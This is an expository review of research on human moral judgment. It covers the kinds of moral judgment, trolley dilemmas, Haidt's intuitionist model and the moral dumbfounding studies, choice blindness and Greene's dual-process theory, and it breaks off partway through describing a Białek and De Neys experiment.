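# Human moral judgment: intuition, reasoning and cultural variation

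## What a moral judgment is and how it is studied

Moral psychology is the scientific study of how people think, feel and act when right and wrong are at stake. Moral psychologists use experiments, interviews and surveys to study what people believe they ought to do and how they come to believe it, whereas moral philosophers ask what people ought to do. The field has grown quickly. In *Modern Moral Psychology*, Malle and Robbins count more than six thousand journal articles since 2010 on moral behavior, moral judgment, sanctions such as punishment, emotions such as guilt, and the talk people use to criticize, excuse and forgive one another. A judgment here means the appraisal of an act, an event or a person against a moral standard. Judgment differs from behavior, and a finding about one may not hold for the other.

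In this research, "moral" contrasts with "non-moral", as in a legal or aesthetic judgment, so a judgment can be moral and still badly mistaken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* notes that psychologists have sometimes shown that a judgment is a moral one and then written as though it were true.

### Four kinds of judgment

Researchers have used the term "moral judgment" for people's answers to very different questions: how bad an act is, whether it is permissible, whether it is morally wrong, and how much blame someone deserves. Malle (2021), in *Moral Judgments*, sorts these judgments into four kinds. An everyday case illustrates the differences. Daniel promises to feed a neighbor's cat over the weekend, but the neighbor comes home on Sunday night to an empty bowl and a hungry cat.

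"This is bad" is an evaluation. People can evaluate anything, including accidents and the weather, and can do so before knowing why something happened. Brain recordings show different responses to good and bad stimuli within 300 to 600 milliseconds, though it is debatable whether such early responses are moral.

"You have to keep a promise like that" is a norm judgment, a statement of what a standard requires, permits or forbids. Such judgments usually concern intentional acts that nobody has performed yet, so the neighbor could have made this one on Friday.

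"What Daniel did was morally wrong" is a wrongness judgment. It fits if Daniel went to a party instead of looking after the cat, but fits badly if he simply forgot, because people reserve the phrase "morally wrong" for intentional violations. Malle drew 100 random uses of the phrase from a large collection of American English and found only one about arguably unintentional behavior.

"Daniel deserves a lot of blame" is a blame judgment. Blame comes in degrees and applies to accidents as well as deliberate acts. To decide how much Daniel deserves, the neighbor has to work out whether he caused the problem, whether he meant to, what his reasons were and, if he did not mean to, whether he could and should have prevented it. Daniel gets little or no blame if he spent the weekend in hospital, but he gets some if he forgot, since he could have set an alarm.

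The evidence that people distinguish the four judgments is uneven. It is fairly good for blame, because when researchers vary an agent's intention and the outcome separately, a bad outcome raises blame more than it raises ratings of wrongness or impermissibility. A study that Linke published in 2012 found a difference between badness and wrongness. How bad participants thought it was to steal $1,000 worth of clothing depended on whether the thief was their mother, a classmate or a foreigner, but how wrong they thought it was did not. "Wrong" and "impermissible" are harder to distinguish, and two research teams found nearly identical ratings for them. Malle replies that both teams asked about finished acts and used rating scales for every question, which may have led people to interpret the questions similarly. That is plausible, but nobody had yet run the systematic comparison needed to settle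 it.

### Intuition, reasoning and the view that came first

A moral intuition is a moral judgment that comes to mind quickly, without awareness of the steps that led to it. Moral reasoning is conscious, step-by-step thinking about what is right or wrong. When the neighbor feels at once that Daniel has let her down, she is having an intuition. If she then considers what he knew and what he could have done, she is reasoning.

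The speed of a judgment doesn't reliably show how much information went into it. Blame draws on causes, intentions and alternatives, yet people can assign it in about 1.6 seconds and need about 2.5 seconds to revise it after learning something new. Fast evaluations come closest to what most psychologists mean by intuition, but Malle suggests using "intuitive" to describe how a judgment arises, so that any of the four kinds may be more or less intuitive.

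For decades the leading theories gave reasoning the central role in moral judgment. Lawrence Kohlberg, an American psychologist who built on Jean Piaget's work with children, gave people stories such as that of Heinz, whose wife is dying and who cannot afford the drug that would save her. He asked whether Heinz should steal the drug, but he cared more about people's reasons than about whether they said yes or no. He sorted the reasons into six stages on three levels. Children start with obedience for fear of punishment, move on to the expectations and laws of their society, and may end with universal principles of justice and rights. *Recognizing Moral Identity as a Cultural Construct* (2017) describes a review of 75 studies in 23 countries that found evidence that the first four stages may be universal. This finding does not extend to the two highest stages, which owe most to Western moral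 philosophy.

Kohlberg's student Elliot Turiel doubted that young children see all rules as commands backed by punishment. From the 1970s on, Turiel and colleagues told children about one child hitting another, or about a child wearing pajamas to school, and then asked whether the act would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it, or if it happened at another school or in another country. By age four, most children said that hitting would still be wrong, and explained that it hurts. They said that wearing pajamas was wrong only where a rule forbade it. Turiel called rules like the one against hitting moral and rules like the one against pajamas conventional, and held that moral rules concern harm, justice and rights.

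The finding about children has held up better than the definition Turiel attached to it. Richard Shweder and colleagues reported in 1987 that Hindu participants in the Indian city of Bhubaneswar treated it as a moral offense for a widow to eat fish. Turiel's group replied that these participants did see harm, because they believed the fish would stir the widow's desires and lead her to offend her dead husband's spirit. Later studies by Berniūnas and colleagues answered that reply by asking participants directly whether anyone was harmed. Many acts that participants called harmless still drew the moral pattern of answers. Condemnation of harmful acts also depends more on place and authority than Turiel's test assumes. *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* (2015) found that adults in seven societies, five of them small-scale, judged a transgression less harshly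 if it happened far away or long ago, or if local authorities approved of it. Kohlberg and Turiel both took the role of reasoning for granted, but the psychologist Jonathan Haidt challenged it in 2001, and Dahl and Srinivasan (2026), in *Moral Development*, still list the dispute between reason and emotion among the field's big open questions.

### Switch and Footbridge

Much of the later research is based on two hypothetical cases from philosophy. Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, imagined the driver of a runaway tram who must choose between a track with five men on it and a track with one. Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, replaced the driver with a passer-by and added a second case. Psychologists call Thomson's two cases Switch and Footbridge.

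In Switch, a runaway trolley is heading for five workmen who cannot get off the track in time. A bystander is next to a switch. If she throws it, the trolley will turn onto a side track and kill one workman there. May she throw the switch?

In Footbridge, the trolley is again heading for five workmen. The bystander is on a footbridge over the track, next to a very large man. Only a heavy weight in the trolley's path will stop it, and the man is the only one at hand. May she push him off the bridge, killing him but saving the five?

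Most participants accept sacrificing one person to save five in Switch but reject it in Footbridge. Researchers use the term "sacrificial dilemma" for any case in which harming one or a few people would save more. They call approval of the sacrifice a utilitarian judgment, after the theory that the right act is the one with the best outcome, and rejection a deontological judgment, after the theory that some duties hold whatever the outcome. These labels describe only the answer, so someone who would throw the switch is not necessarily a utilitarian.

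Philosophers and psychologists have looked to three distinctions to explain the pattern. One is between harm as a means and harm as a side effect. Thomson's test is to imagine that the one person vanishes just before the bystander acts. In Switch she can still save the five, so his death was a side effect. In Footbridge she cannot, because his body was her means of saving them. According to the doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas, this difference can matter morally. Joseph Mangan's 1949 version, reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, permits an act with both a good and a bad effect if it meets four conditions. The act itself must be good or neutral, the person must intend only the good effect, the bad effect must not produce the good one, and there must be a grave enough reason to accept the bad effect. Lack of intent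 is therefore not enough to justify harm. For example, a doctor may not treat the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine, even if she does not intend to kill the patient.

Thomson did not think that the distinction solved her puzzle. She imagined a side track that loops back to the main track, so that the trolley would hit the five from behind if the one man's body did not stop it. His death is now a means of saving the five, as in Footbridge, yet she could not believe that a few extra yards of track made it wrong to throw the switch. She argued instead that pushing a man off a bridge violates his rights whether or not it kills him, while turning a trolley violates nobody's rights. In 2008 she changed her mind and argued that the bystander may not turn the trolley.

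The distinction between acts and omissions, or more exactly between doing harm and allowing it, separates the two options within each dilemma. The bystander either kills one person or lets five die, so the distinction cannot by itself explain why the two dilemmas get different answers. Foot used it to contrast a tram driver with a judge. The driver will kill someone whichever way he steers, so he should kill as few as he can. A judge who has an innocent man executed to stop a deadly riot kills one person where he would otherwise have let five die, and the duty not to harm is stricter than the duty to help. Doing and allowing do not always match moving and keeping still. In an example of Foot's, an actor who fails to turn up spoils the performance himself rather than merely allowing someone else to spoil it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* gives a reverse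 case, in which a benefactor lets a child starve by phoning to cancel a regular payment.

Another feature is personal force, which means doing harm directly with one's own muscles. It is present in Footbridge but not in Switch. Personal force affects participants' judgments in experiments, although Thomson saw no moral importance in it. She thought that if wobbling a handrail would make the man fall, wobbling it would be just as bad as pushing him. Because Footbridge differs from Switch in both means and force, researchers wrote further versions that vary one feature at a time. *Beyond Trolleyology* (2024) reports that people found the harm least acceptable when it was both intended and the result of personal force. *Moral judgment reloaded* (2014) confirmed both influences with a larger set of dilemmas, and found that participants were also more willing to sacrifice someone when their own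 life was at stake and when the victim would have died anyway. Such results do not show how these features affect judgment. As *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations* (2020) points out, a push could lower approval by strengthening the reluctance to harm, by weakening the inclination to save more lives, or by doing both.

### How the experiments work

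In a typical study, participants read a case of a few sentences and answer a question about it, often on a scale such as 1 ("not at all wrong") to 7 ("extremely wrong"). Most participants come from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies. The researchers write two versions of the case that differ in one detail and randomly assign each participant to read one of them. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in age, politics, mood and everything else, so if their answers differ by more than chance would produce, the detail is the likely cause.

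This method only works if participants answer the question that the researchers meant to ask. In a 2015 experiment by Malle and colleagues, 65% of one group said that throwing the switch was permissible. If "wrong" were simply the opposite of "permissible", about 35% of a second group should have called it morally wrong, but 49% did. The second group also learned what the agent had decided, so the wording was not the only difference, but measured approval clearly depends on how the question is asked. Researchers also usually ask different questions about different topics. They ask about permissibility in dilemmas, wrongness in cases of sexual or bodily impurity, and blame in cases of harm. An apparent difference between how people judge two moral topics can therefore result from the different questions they were asked.

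To compare studies that use different scales, psychologists convert results into an effect size. Suppose one group gives an average rating of 5.0 and the other 4.4, and individual ratings have a standard deviation (a measure of how far they spread around the average) of 1.5. The effect size is

d = (5.0 − 4.4) / 1.5 = 0.4.

A related measure, g, is d with a slight correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 is a large one, but even with a large effect, the two groups' ratings overlap a lot. Suppose we compare the ratings of one random member from each group. If the groups did not differ, each person would be equally likely to give the higher rating, or 50 times in 100. If ratings follow a bell curve, the member of the harsher group gives the higher rating about 56 times in 100 when d is 0.2, 61 times when it is 0.4, and 71 times when it is 0.8.

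One study gives only a rough estimate. With 50 people in each group, the margin of error on d is about 0.4 in either direction, so an observed d of 0.4 is compatible with almost no effect and with a large one. A meta-analysis averages the results of many studies, giving more weight to the more precise ones, which are usually larger. It also shows how much the results vary across studies, which can matter more than the average.

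Pooling studies cannot correct for bias in which results were published, though. Journals have long preferred statistically significant results, which by the usual convention are results that would turn up less than one time in twenty if there were no effect. With 50 people per group, d has to reach about 0.4 to be significant. If the true effect is 0.2, every significant result in the expected direction from a study of that size will be at least double the true effect, and averaging a hundred of them will give a very precise estimate that is also at least double.

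Statisticians have several ways to correct for this publication bias. Some methods test whether small studies report bigger effects than large ones and, if they do, extrapolate to the result expected from a study with no sampling error. Others estimate how much less likely non-significant results are to be published than significant ones, and reweight the published results accordingly. All of these methods depend on assumptions about why some studies are missing, and they can give widely different estimates from the same data. Small studies may also show bigger effects for reasons other than publication bias, such as a stronger experimental treatment. A corrected estimate near zero is a reason to doubt that an effect exists, but it does not prove that there is none.

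In a registered report, researchers submit their question, sample size and planned analysis to a journal, and reviewers criticize the plan. Before anyone collects data, the journal commits to publishing the study. A null result can then be published as easily as a positive one, and the researchers cannot quietly pick whichever analysis worked. Preregistration is weaker because researchers file a dated plan, but the journal can still decide whether to publish after seeing the results. Large replications, in which many laboratories run the same procedure, make the estimate of an effect more precise. One such project, published in 2025, re-examined the well-known finding that infants prefer a puppet that helps another puppet to one that hinders it. Dahl and Srinivasan now describe scholars as divided over whether that finding replicates.

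## Moral intuition and the reasons people give afterwards

When Daniel's neighbor finds the empty bowl, she feels at once that he has let her down. If a friend asks why, she says that he promised. Kohlberg would have treated her answer as a guide to how she reached the judgment. But in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, Haidt (2001) argued that an intuition usually produces the judgment first, and the person then looks for arguments to support it.

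Haidt defines an intuition as including a feeling of approval or disapproval, but he counts both intuition and reasoning as kinds of cognition, so he is not setting emotion against thought. His claim is about how people actually judge. He does not recommend that they trust their intuitions, and thought that doing so could lead to disastrous public policy.

### The six links of the social intuitionist model

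Haidt's social intuitionist model has six links, four of which form its core. In the intuitive judgment link, a person sees or hears about an event and a verdict appears in her mind. In the post hoc reasoning link, she then searches for arguments to support that verdict.

The other two core links run from one person to another. In the reasoned persuasion link, the neighbor tells a friend her arguments. Haidt thinks such arguments seldom persuade anyone, and that when they do, it is by giving the listener a new intuition. The friend might picture the cat waiting by its bowl and start to feel angry himself. In the social persuasion link, the friend begins to share the neighbor's view without hearing any argument, because he likes her and knows she is angry with Daniel.

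The last two links operate within one person, and Haidt considers them rarer. In the reasoned judgment link, someone uses logic to override her first intuition. This happens mainly when the intuition is weak and she has attention to spare. If the intuition is strong, she may still feel it after stating a different verdict. In the private reflection link, she has a new intuition while thinking, often by putting herself in someone else's place. The neighbor might imagine Daniel lying in a hospital bed and feel sorry for him. She can then go with the stronger of her two intuitions or apply a rule to choose between them.

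In Haidt's account of moral conversation, one person's arguments may set off an intuition in the other, who then argues back. The two tend to converge if at least one of them starts without a strong intuition, but arguing may drive them further apart if they start with strong and opposite ones, as in a debate over abortion. Haidt doubts that people often question their own verdicts in private, but critics often leave out this influence between people and write as though he had denied that reasons matter.

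Much of his evidence came from research outside morality, so he offered the model as a plausible alternative, not an established fact. In a 1966 experiment, participants took electric shocks, some after swallowing a dummy pill that supposedly produced the same symptoms as a shock. The pill group put up with four times as much shock, apparently because they blamed the pill for their pounding hearts. Only a quarter of them said they had thought of this. The others made up explanations, such as having got used to shocks by building radios as a teenager.

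Haidt also reinterpreted older findings about moral reasons. Turiel and colleagues had found that people who believe life begins at conception generally oppose abortion, and took the belief to be a cause of the judgment. Haidt pointed out that the correlation could equally arise if people first feel that abortion is wrong and then adopt the belief to justify it.

Calling moral reasons "post hoc" can mean that people think of them only after judging, that they are false reports of what caused the judgment, or that they have no effect on anyone's judgments. Evidence for one of these claims does not establish the others. Someone may think of the words "he promised" a minute after getting angry and still be right that the broken promise caused the anger. A reason that played no part in one person's judgment may also change a friend's. Haidt holds that people usually think of their reasons after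 judging and often misidentify what caused the judgment, but his model also includes the influence of one person's reasons on another's judgment.

### The argument from moral dumbfounding

Haidt opened his article with a story about a brother and sister, Julie and Mark, who are traveling in France on summer vacation. One night they decide to have sex. She is on the pill, and he also uses a condom. They enjoy it but decide not to do it again, and they keep it a secret, which makes them feel closer. Haidt then asks whether it was OK for them to do this.

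In *Moral dumbfounding*, a university report that was never peer reviewed, Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000) presented this story to about 30 students at the University of Virginia. An interviewer argued against the reasons the students gave. If they mentioned inbreeding, the interviewer pointed out that the couple used two forms of birth control, and if they mentioned emotional harm, that the couple felt closer. Many students ended up saying that they could not explain why the act was wrong but just knew it was. The researchers used the term moral dumbfounding for holding to a moral verdict while admitting that one has no reason for it. Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) quote the original figures in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*. Only 20% of the students approved of the act at the start, and only 32% at the end.

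The case became very influential. Cushman, Young and Greene (2010), in *Our multi-system moral psychology*, describe people's inability to give a rational basis for strong convictions as a central motivation for the turn from reasoning to intuition. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. People condemn Julie and Mark while accepting that the act harmed nobody.
2. They have no other reason to condemn it, because the interviewer has refuted whatever they offered.
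3. They keep the verdict anyway.
4. If reasons had produced the verdict, it would have gone when the reasons went.

It follows that reasons did not produce the verdict.

People do stick to their moral judgment when it is challenged. When Royzman and colleagues interviewed 28 students, 21 condemned the act, and none of the 19 who heard the counterarguments changed their minds. The other premises are much weaker.

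Participants do not accept that the act was harmless. Royzman and colleagues asked 24 students to rate how believable they found parts of the story, from 0 to 100. The students readily believed that the pair would keep their secret (83 on average), but not that the relationship would stay unharmed (25) or that there would be no bad consequences for the pair or those close to them (20).

The interviewer stops people from giving their reasons more than he refutes those reasons. The 21 students who condemned the act first chose their reasons from a list. Nineteen of them then heard the counterargument, which ended by calling it "a given that no harm has occurred or will occur", and were asked for their reasons again. The average number of listed reasons fell from 2.0 to 0.3. Fifteen students endorsed a statement that they had no strong reason but just felt the act was wrong, most of them after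 the counterargument. Yet all 21 still expected bad consequences. When the researchers pointed out the inconsistency to 17 of them, all agreed that they had been wrong to drop their reasons. Most said they had felt pressed to do so or had thought they were supposed to assume no harm.

People may also have reasons that don't involve harm. Someone may hold that incest is wrong in itself, but the original researchers treated such statements as signs of having no reason. They also counted students as dumbfounded for refusing juice in which a sterilized cockroach had been dipped, though the unpleasantness of drinking it is a good reason to refuse. An interviewer who accepts only harm as a reason will find more dumbfounded people among those with other moral concerns. This may partly explain why conservatives were dumbfounded more often than liberals in a 2001 study of sexual issues by Haidt and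 Matthew Hersh.

To find out how many people truly lacked a reason, Royzman and colleagues surveyed 53 students over several weeks. Fourteen believed both that the act was harmless and that breaking a moral norm is wrong only if it harms someone. The researchers interviewed the four of these who had condemned the act. One withdrew the verdict, another gave up the principle, and a third said he had only been reporting what society thinks. The fourth, 1 of the 53 students surveyed, kept his verdict and could not reconcile it with his principles.

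This figure makes dumbfounding look rarer than the data warrant, because about 17 of the 53 students had no objection to the act and so could not be dumbfounded. Only four people condemned it without a reason, which is too few to estimate a rate. Comparing groups is more informative. Students who had some reason to condemn the act did so more often (about 32 of 39) than those who had none (4 of 14).

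But Haidt's question about abortion applies here too. The students gave their verdicts four weeks before the survey asked about harm, so the verdicts may have shaped the beliefs. Royzman and colleagues accept that people often infer harm from wrongness, but reply that a belief formed this way can still be sincere. That is enough to show that these students were not dumbfounded, but not that their reasons produced their verdicts. Royzman and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that the reactions are wholly in line with rationalism.

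Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong (2019), in *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding*, came closer to testing causation. They pointed out that people can accept that the story ends well and still object to the risk, just as they condemn a drunk driver who gets home safely. In their version of the story, Julie and Mark are cousins. The more likely participants thought it that the act could have caused harm, the more wrong they judged it (a correlation of about 0.6, where 1 would be a perfect match). Disgust predicted wrongness even better, at 0.8. Some participants then read three ways the story could have gone badly, such as the birth control failing, while others read three neutral changes, such as a trip to Switzerland. On a seven-point scale of wrongness, the first group rated the act 5.04 on average and the second group 4.57 (d = 0.23). The effect was similar for a story about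 a woman who eats flesh from a corpse (d = 0.29). Thinking about risk therefore makes people somewhat harsher, but these small effects do not show that risk accounts for most of the condemnation.

People may keep a moral verdict even after every reason that produced it has been refuted. In a 1980 experiment by Anderson, Lepper and Ross, participants read cases suggesting either that risk-takers make good firefighters or that they make bad ones. The researchers then told them that the evidence was worthless, but participants still believed most of what they had concluded from it. The evidence had plainly caused their belief, so keeping a judgment after losing a reason for it is weak evidence that the reason never mattered.

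### Replications of dumbfounding

Cillian McHugh and colleagues have defended dumbfounding as a real effect. In 2017 they replicated the original interviews and developed a computer-based version. In 2020 they challenged how Royzman's team had excluded people, since someone who picks a principle from a list may never have thought of it before and may not apply it to other cases. *It's wrong but I can't explain why!*, McHugh's 2018 doctoral thesis, reports that people often could not state the principles that supposedly guided them, and applied them inconsistently across contexts. The team estimated that Royzman's criteria had a false exclusion rate of 50%, against less than 10% for their own, and some dumbfounded answers remained under the stricter rules.

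All the evidence on dumbfounding came from WEIRD samples until McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Just wrong?*, tested students in China, adults in India, and a mixed group mainly from the Middle East and North Africa. Participants judged a case, read three counterarguments, and then chose between "there is nothing wrong", "it's wrong and I can provide a valid reason" and "it's wrong but I can't think of a reason". Only participants who chose the last answer counted as dumbfounded. The table shows how many did.

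| Case | China (42 people) | India (181 people) | Middle East and North Africa (253 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heinz steals the drug | 19% | 11% | 12% |
| Pushing a man off a bridge to save five | 21% | 26% | 19% |
| Sex between siblings | 17% | 18% | not used |
| Eating flesh from a corpse | 31% | 24% | not used |
| Breaking a promise to a dying mother | not used | not used | 9% |
| Eating the family's dead dog | not used | not used | 16% |

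About half of the Chinese and Indian participants gave a dumbfounded answer to at least one of their four cases. Leaving out people who saw nothing wrong would raise the percentages. In India, for example, 30% of those who still condemned the incest said they had no reason.

It is less clear what a dumbfounded answer means. The case of pushing a man off a bridge produced the most dumbfounded answers in two of the three regions, even though everyone who condemns the push has a reason, since it kills him. Many participants may have had a reason but been unable or unwilling to put it into words, because those who said they had a valid reason then had to type it in. A lecturer's course notes, *Moral Dumbfounding*, raise the similar worry that people in the online studies were rushing.

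A good objection to Royzman and colleagues is that interviewing people about incest alone cannot test the original study's prediction, which concerned a difference between cases. According to *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, the original researchers expected students to reason about the Heinz dilemma but to be at a loss over incest and cannibalism. McHugh's 2017 interviews found a clear difference between the two types of case. The Chinese and Indian data did not show one, which counts against the idea that dumbfounding is limited to harmless taboos.

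McHugh and colleagues propose a different explanation, in which people learn to sort acts into right and wrong through practice, much as they learn other categories. People rarely discuss taboo acts, so they may learn that incest is wrong without ever hearing why. The same process can also make a judgment automatic after someone has reached it many times by reasoning.

### How well people can report the causes of their judgments

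Haidt and Björklund reported in 2008, with few details, that distracting people with an attention task made dumbfounding more common but did not change their judgments. This supports the claim that reasons come after judgments, because distraction should change judgments if reasoning produces most of them. McHugh and others confirmed in 2023 that distraction can make people less likely to give reasons, but they could not determine whether it does so in the incest case.

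The reasons people give afterwards correctly identify some influences on their moral judgments but miss others. Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006) tested three principles: that harm by action is worse than harm by omission, that harm as a means is worse than harm as a side effect, and that harm through physical contact is worse than harm without it. Participants judged pairs of cases that differed in only one of these respects, then explained why they had answered differently. They generally mentioned action and contact, but few could state the distinction between means and side effects. Hauser and colleagues (2007) likewise found that judgments fitted the doctrine of double effect across differences in age, education, religion and nationality, although most participants could not give a justification that accounted for their judgments. An influence that people miss may therefore still have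 the structure of a principle rather than being a bare feeling.

Stronger evidence of false reports comes from a study that used a magic trick. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a Swedish park to rate their agreement with twelve moral statements from 1 to 9. Some rated general principles and others rated current issues, such as whether the government should be allowed to monitor e-mail to fight crime and terrorism. The survey was on a clipboard, with a slip of paper lightly glued over part of the first page. When participants folded that page over the back, the slip stuck to the clipboard and exposed a new set of statements, two of which were the reverse of those they had rated. Their ratings stayed the same, so someone who had agreed that surveillance should be forbidden now seemed to have agreed that it should be permitted. The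 researchers asked participants to read some answers aloud and explain them.

The researchers call the failure to notice such a switch "choice blindness". Of the participants, 69% accepted at least one reversed answer. Three raters who did not know which answers had been switched judged that 53% of participants argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. Participants noticed reversals more often when they held a strong opinion, but they still missed 31% of the reversals of ratings at the very ends of the scale.

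The reasons people gave for a reversed answer cannot be accurate reports of what led them to the original one. This result fits Haidt's account of post hoc reasoning but is awkward for his account of intuition. Hall and colleagues point out that if a gut feeling had produced the original answer, the reversed one should have felt wrong. Participants may also have already seen reasons on both sides and used whichever fitted the answer in front of them, though this would be easier with government surveillance than with incest.

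### Whether arguments change minds

Haidt thought that people expect too much from moral argument. They believe that their own views rest on reasons, so they expect opponents to give way once their reasons have been refuted. Haidt compared this to wagging a dog's tail by hand and expecting the dog to be happy. Stanley and colleagues cite a 2018 study that supports his pessimism. Participants chose between two options in moral dilemmas and then assessed reasons for and against their choice. They rarely changed their minds, and often became more confident. But Stanley and colleagues also cite a 2015 study by Horne and colleagues in which many people revised a judgment after being reminded of a principle they accepted.

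In 2012, Paxton, Ungar and Greene tested whether arguments affect people's judgments of the Julie and Mark case. Participants read either a strong or a weak argument that the act was acceptable. The strong argument was that people evolved to feel disgust at incest because inbreeding harms children, so the feeling is no guide to a case in which contraception rules out pregnancy. The weak one was that the act added to the amount of love in the world. The strong argument led to more acceptance than the weak one among participants who had to wait two minutes before answering, but the quality of the argument made no clear difference among those who could answer at once. This was a single experiment, and it takes a large sample to show reliably that an effect is present in one condition and absent in another. Still, it suggests that people can respond to the quality of an argument, even about incest,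 if they take the time.

In an experiment published in 2020, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer studied arguments outside the laboratory by assigning 1,332 university students to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Each group read a philosophical article and discussed the topic for 50 minutes, and could also watch a video. Afterwards, 43% of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group. The researchers also obtained campus food receipts for 495 of the students. The share of larger purchases that contained meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat group and stayed at 52% in the charity group.

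These results show that reasons can have an effect, which Haidt never denied. He could say that the article gave students new intuitions about animals, or that they picked up their classmates' opinions in the discussion. In a follow-up published in 2021, all the students in the meat-ethics classes read and discussed an argument for vegetarianism, and half also watched a film with footage of factory farms. The film made no detectable difference to their opinions, so vivid images were apparently not essential. But a written argument can also stir feelings, and if every successful argument is assumed to have triggered an intuition, no experiment could show that reasons work in any other way. The incest experiment is harder to explain this way, because the strong argument gave people grounds to discount their disgust without offering a rival feeling.

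## The dual-process theory of deontological and utilitarian judgment

Haidt gave conscious reasoning only a small part in how individuals reach moral judgments. Joshua Greene, an American philosopher and psychologist, gave it a larger part, mainly in utilitarian judgments. On Greene's account, the thought of pushing the man in Footbridge sets off an immediate feeling that it would be wrong, and most people go along with it. The minority who approve of pushing him have counted the lives at stake and overridden the feeling. Switch sets off little or no such feeling, so most people decide by counting lives.

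### What the theory claims

Greene starts from a distinction that psychologists also use outside morality, between Type 1 processing, which is fast, effortless and unconscious, and Type 2 processing, which is slow, effortful and conscious. He proposes that Type 1 processing typically leads to deontological judgments and Type 2 processing to utilitarian ones.

Greene also claims that the deontological response is emotional. This is a separate claim, because a response can be fast without involving much emotion, as when an experienced driver brakes at a red light. Finally, he claims that the two processes compete when they favor different answers, so approving of the push takes effort. Experiments that limit people's time or attention can test whether utilitarian judgments take more effort, but they reveal little about emotion.

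Greene goes further and uses the theory to argue that utilitarian judgments deserve more trust than deontological ones. In *Morality, Normativity, and the Good System 2 Fallacy*, De Neys (2020) warns against assuming that deliberate thinking is correct by definition.

### The founding evidence

In 2001, Greene and colleagues scanned people's brains while they judged moral dilemmas. In "personal" dilemmas, such as Footbridge, the agent kills or seriously injures a particular person, and the harm doesn't come from redirecting an existing threat. Other dilemmas, such as Switch, are "impersonal". Personal dilemmas produced more activity in regions that researchers then associated with emotion, including the medial prefrontal cortex, and less in regions associated with working memory, which holds information in mind during reasoning. People were also slow to approve of personal harms, as if they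 first had to overcome a feeling.

Quinlan and Cohen (2025) point out in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* that the scans showed a difference between dilemmas, not between people who approved and people who disapproved. The response times were also misleading. McGuire and colleagues (2009) reanalyzed them and traced the result to a few dilemmas in which almost everyone rejected the harm. Without those dilemmas, the predicted pattern disappeared.

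In 2004, Greene's team compared brain activity across people's answers to difficult personal dilemmas. In one, the only way to save a group of townspeople is to kill a crying baby. When people approved of such acts, they showed more activity in part of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which Greene associated with abstract reasoning and self-control, but also in a region associated with emotion. Inferring a mental process from an active brain region is risky because most regions take part in many processes. Later research linked some of the supposed emotion regions to how much detail people hold in mind.

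Studies of patients with brain damage provide better evidence about causes. In 2007, Koenigs and colleagues tested six patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region in the lower middle part of the front of the brain. The patients had weak emotional responses, measured by changes in how well their skin conducted electricity. In personal dilemmas on which people tend to disagree, they approved of the sacrifice much more often than healthy people or patients with damage elsewhere in the brain. Several other teams have found similar results. These findings support Greene's claim that emotion makes people reject such sacrifices, but they do not show that people who approve of them do so through effortful reasoning.

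The main early evidence about effort came from a 2008 experiment with 82 participants. They read dilemmas as the text moved across a screen, and some also had to watch a stream of digits and press a key whenever a 5 appeared. This extra task, or cognitive load, slowed utilitarian judgments but not deontological ones. It did not make utilitarian judgments less common, although the theory suggested that it might.

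In 2009, Greene and colleagues investigated which features of Footbridge trigger the emotional response. About 31% of participants approved of pushing the man with one's hands, and 33% approved of pushing him with a pole. When a switch opened a trapdoor under him instead, approval rose to 59% if the agent stood beside him and 63% if the agent was far away. Approval therefore depended much more on whether the agent used personal force than on touch or distance. Yet most participants approved of personal force when the death was only a side effect, as when the agent knocked someone off a narrow footbridge while running to reach a switch. A later replication in 45 countries also found an effect of personal force.

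### Whether utilitarian judgments take more effort

If Greene is right about effort, people should make fewer utilitarian judgments when they are rushed or distracted, and more when they stop to think. A 2024 meta-analysis pooled 68 studies of this prediction, with 14,003 participants. In these studies, researchers gave people a second task, tired or stressed them beforehand, encouraged them to deliberate or to trust their gut, or changed how long they had to answer.

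The average effect was in the predicted direction but tiny (g = 0.06, 95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.12, p = 0.057). At this size, a random member of the group that deliberated more would give a more utilitarian answer than a random member of the other group about 52 times in 100, instead of 50. Even this estimate may be too high, because small studies with results against the theory were suspiciously rare. A correction for publication bias that adds estimates of the missing results moved the average to −0.02. Another correction gave −0.11, though that method tends to overcorrect.

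Greene had recommended testing the theory only with personal dilemmas that divide people, but studies that did so don't support the prediction either, with an average effect of 0.05. A better defense is that the methods may not have changed how people thought. Studies that checked for such a change and reported finding it had an average effect of 0.11, but this was not reliably different from the others. If the methods usually failed, the studies can neither refute nor support the theory. Results also varied widely between studies, so deliberation may matter in some conditions even if it makes little difference on average.

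One explanation for the weak effects is that people need hardly any effort to see that five deaths are worse than one. Białek and De Neys (2017), in *Dual processes and moral conflict*, distinguished three ways the two kinds of processing might interact. In a serial model, people start with an emotional intuition and only some go on to deliberate. In a parallel model, everyone starts both processes at once. In a hybrid model, people have two competing intuitions before they deliberate, one against the harm and one for saving more lives.

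To decide between these models, Białek and De Neys looked for signs of conflict in people who rejected the sacrifice. Participants judged ordinary dilemmas and reversed ones, in which the agent would kill five people to save one. Both moral considerations count against acting in the reversed version, so it should cause no conflict. While judging the dilemmas, participants had to remember a simple or complicated pattern of dots.

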